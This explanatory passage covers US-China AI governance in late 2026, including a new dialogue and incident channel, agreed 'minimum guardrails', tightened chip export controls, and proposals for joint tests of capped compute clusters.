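By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to observe some basic rules, but not to limit chips or training. At a September summit in Washington, they established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. Two months later, the public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

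On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. That week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

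The military commitment is the kind one would expect from Vaynman and Volpe's theory. They suggested in 2023 that when a technology falls into the dead zone, governments might do better to regulate behavior than possession. The drawback is that other countries can respond only after someone has broken the rule.

The new US-China dialogue may stay modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments to exchange technical practices and leave export controls and access to American models out of the talks. Excluding these topics would make the talks easier, but it would also remove two of the main things the United States could offer in return for a cap.

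Joint technical tests would fit within such a dialogue. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. For AI, Daley wants much shorter cycles, which could begin with unofficial exercises. American and Chinese engineers could build a small capped cluster, run publicly available models on it and try to defeat the cap. They would need no treaty to start, and neither country would have to reveal a secret model or open a working data center.
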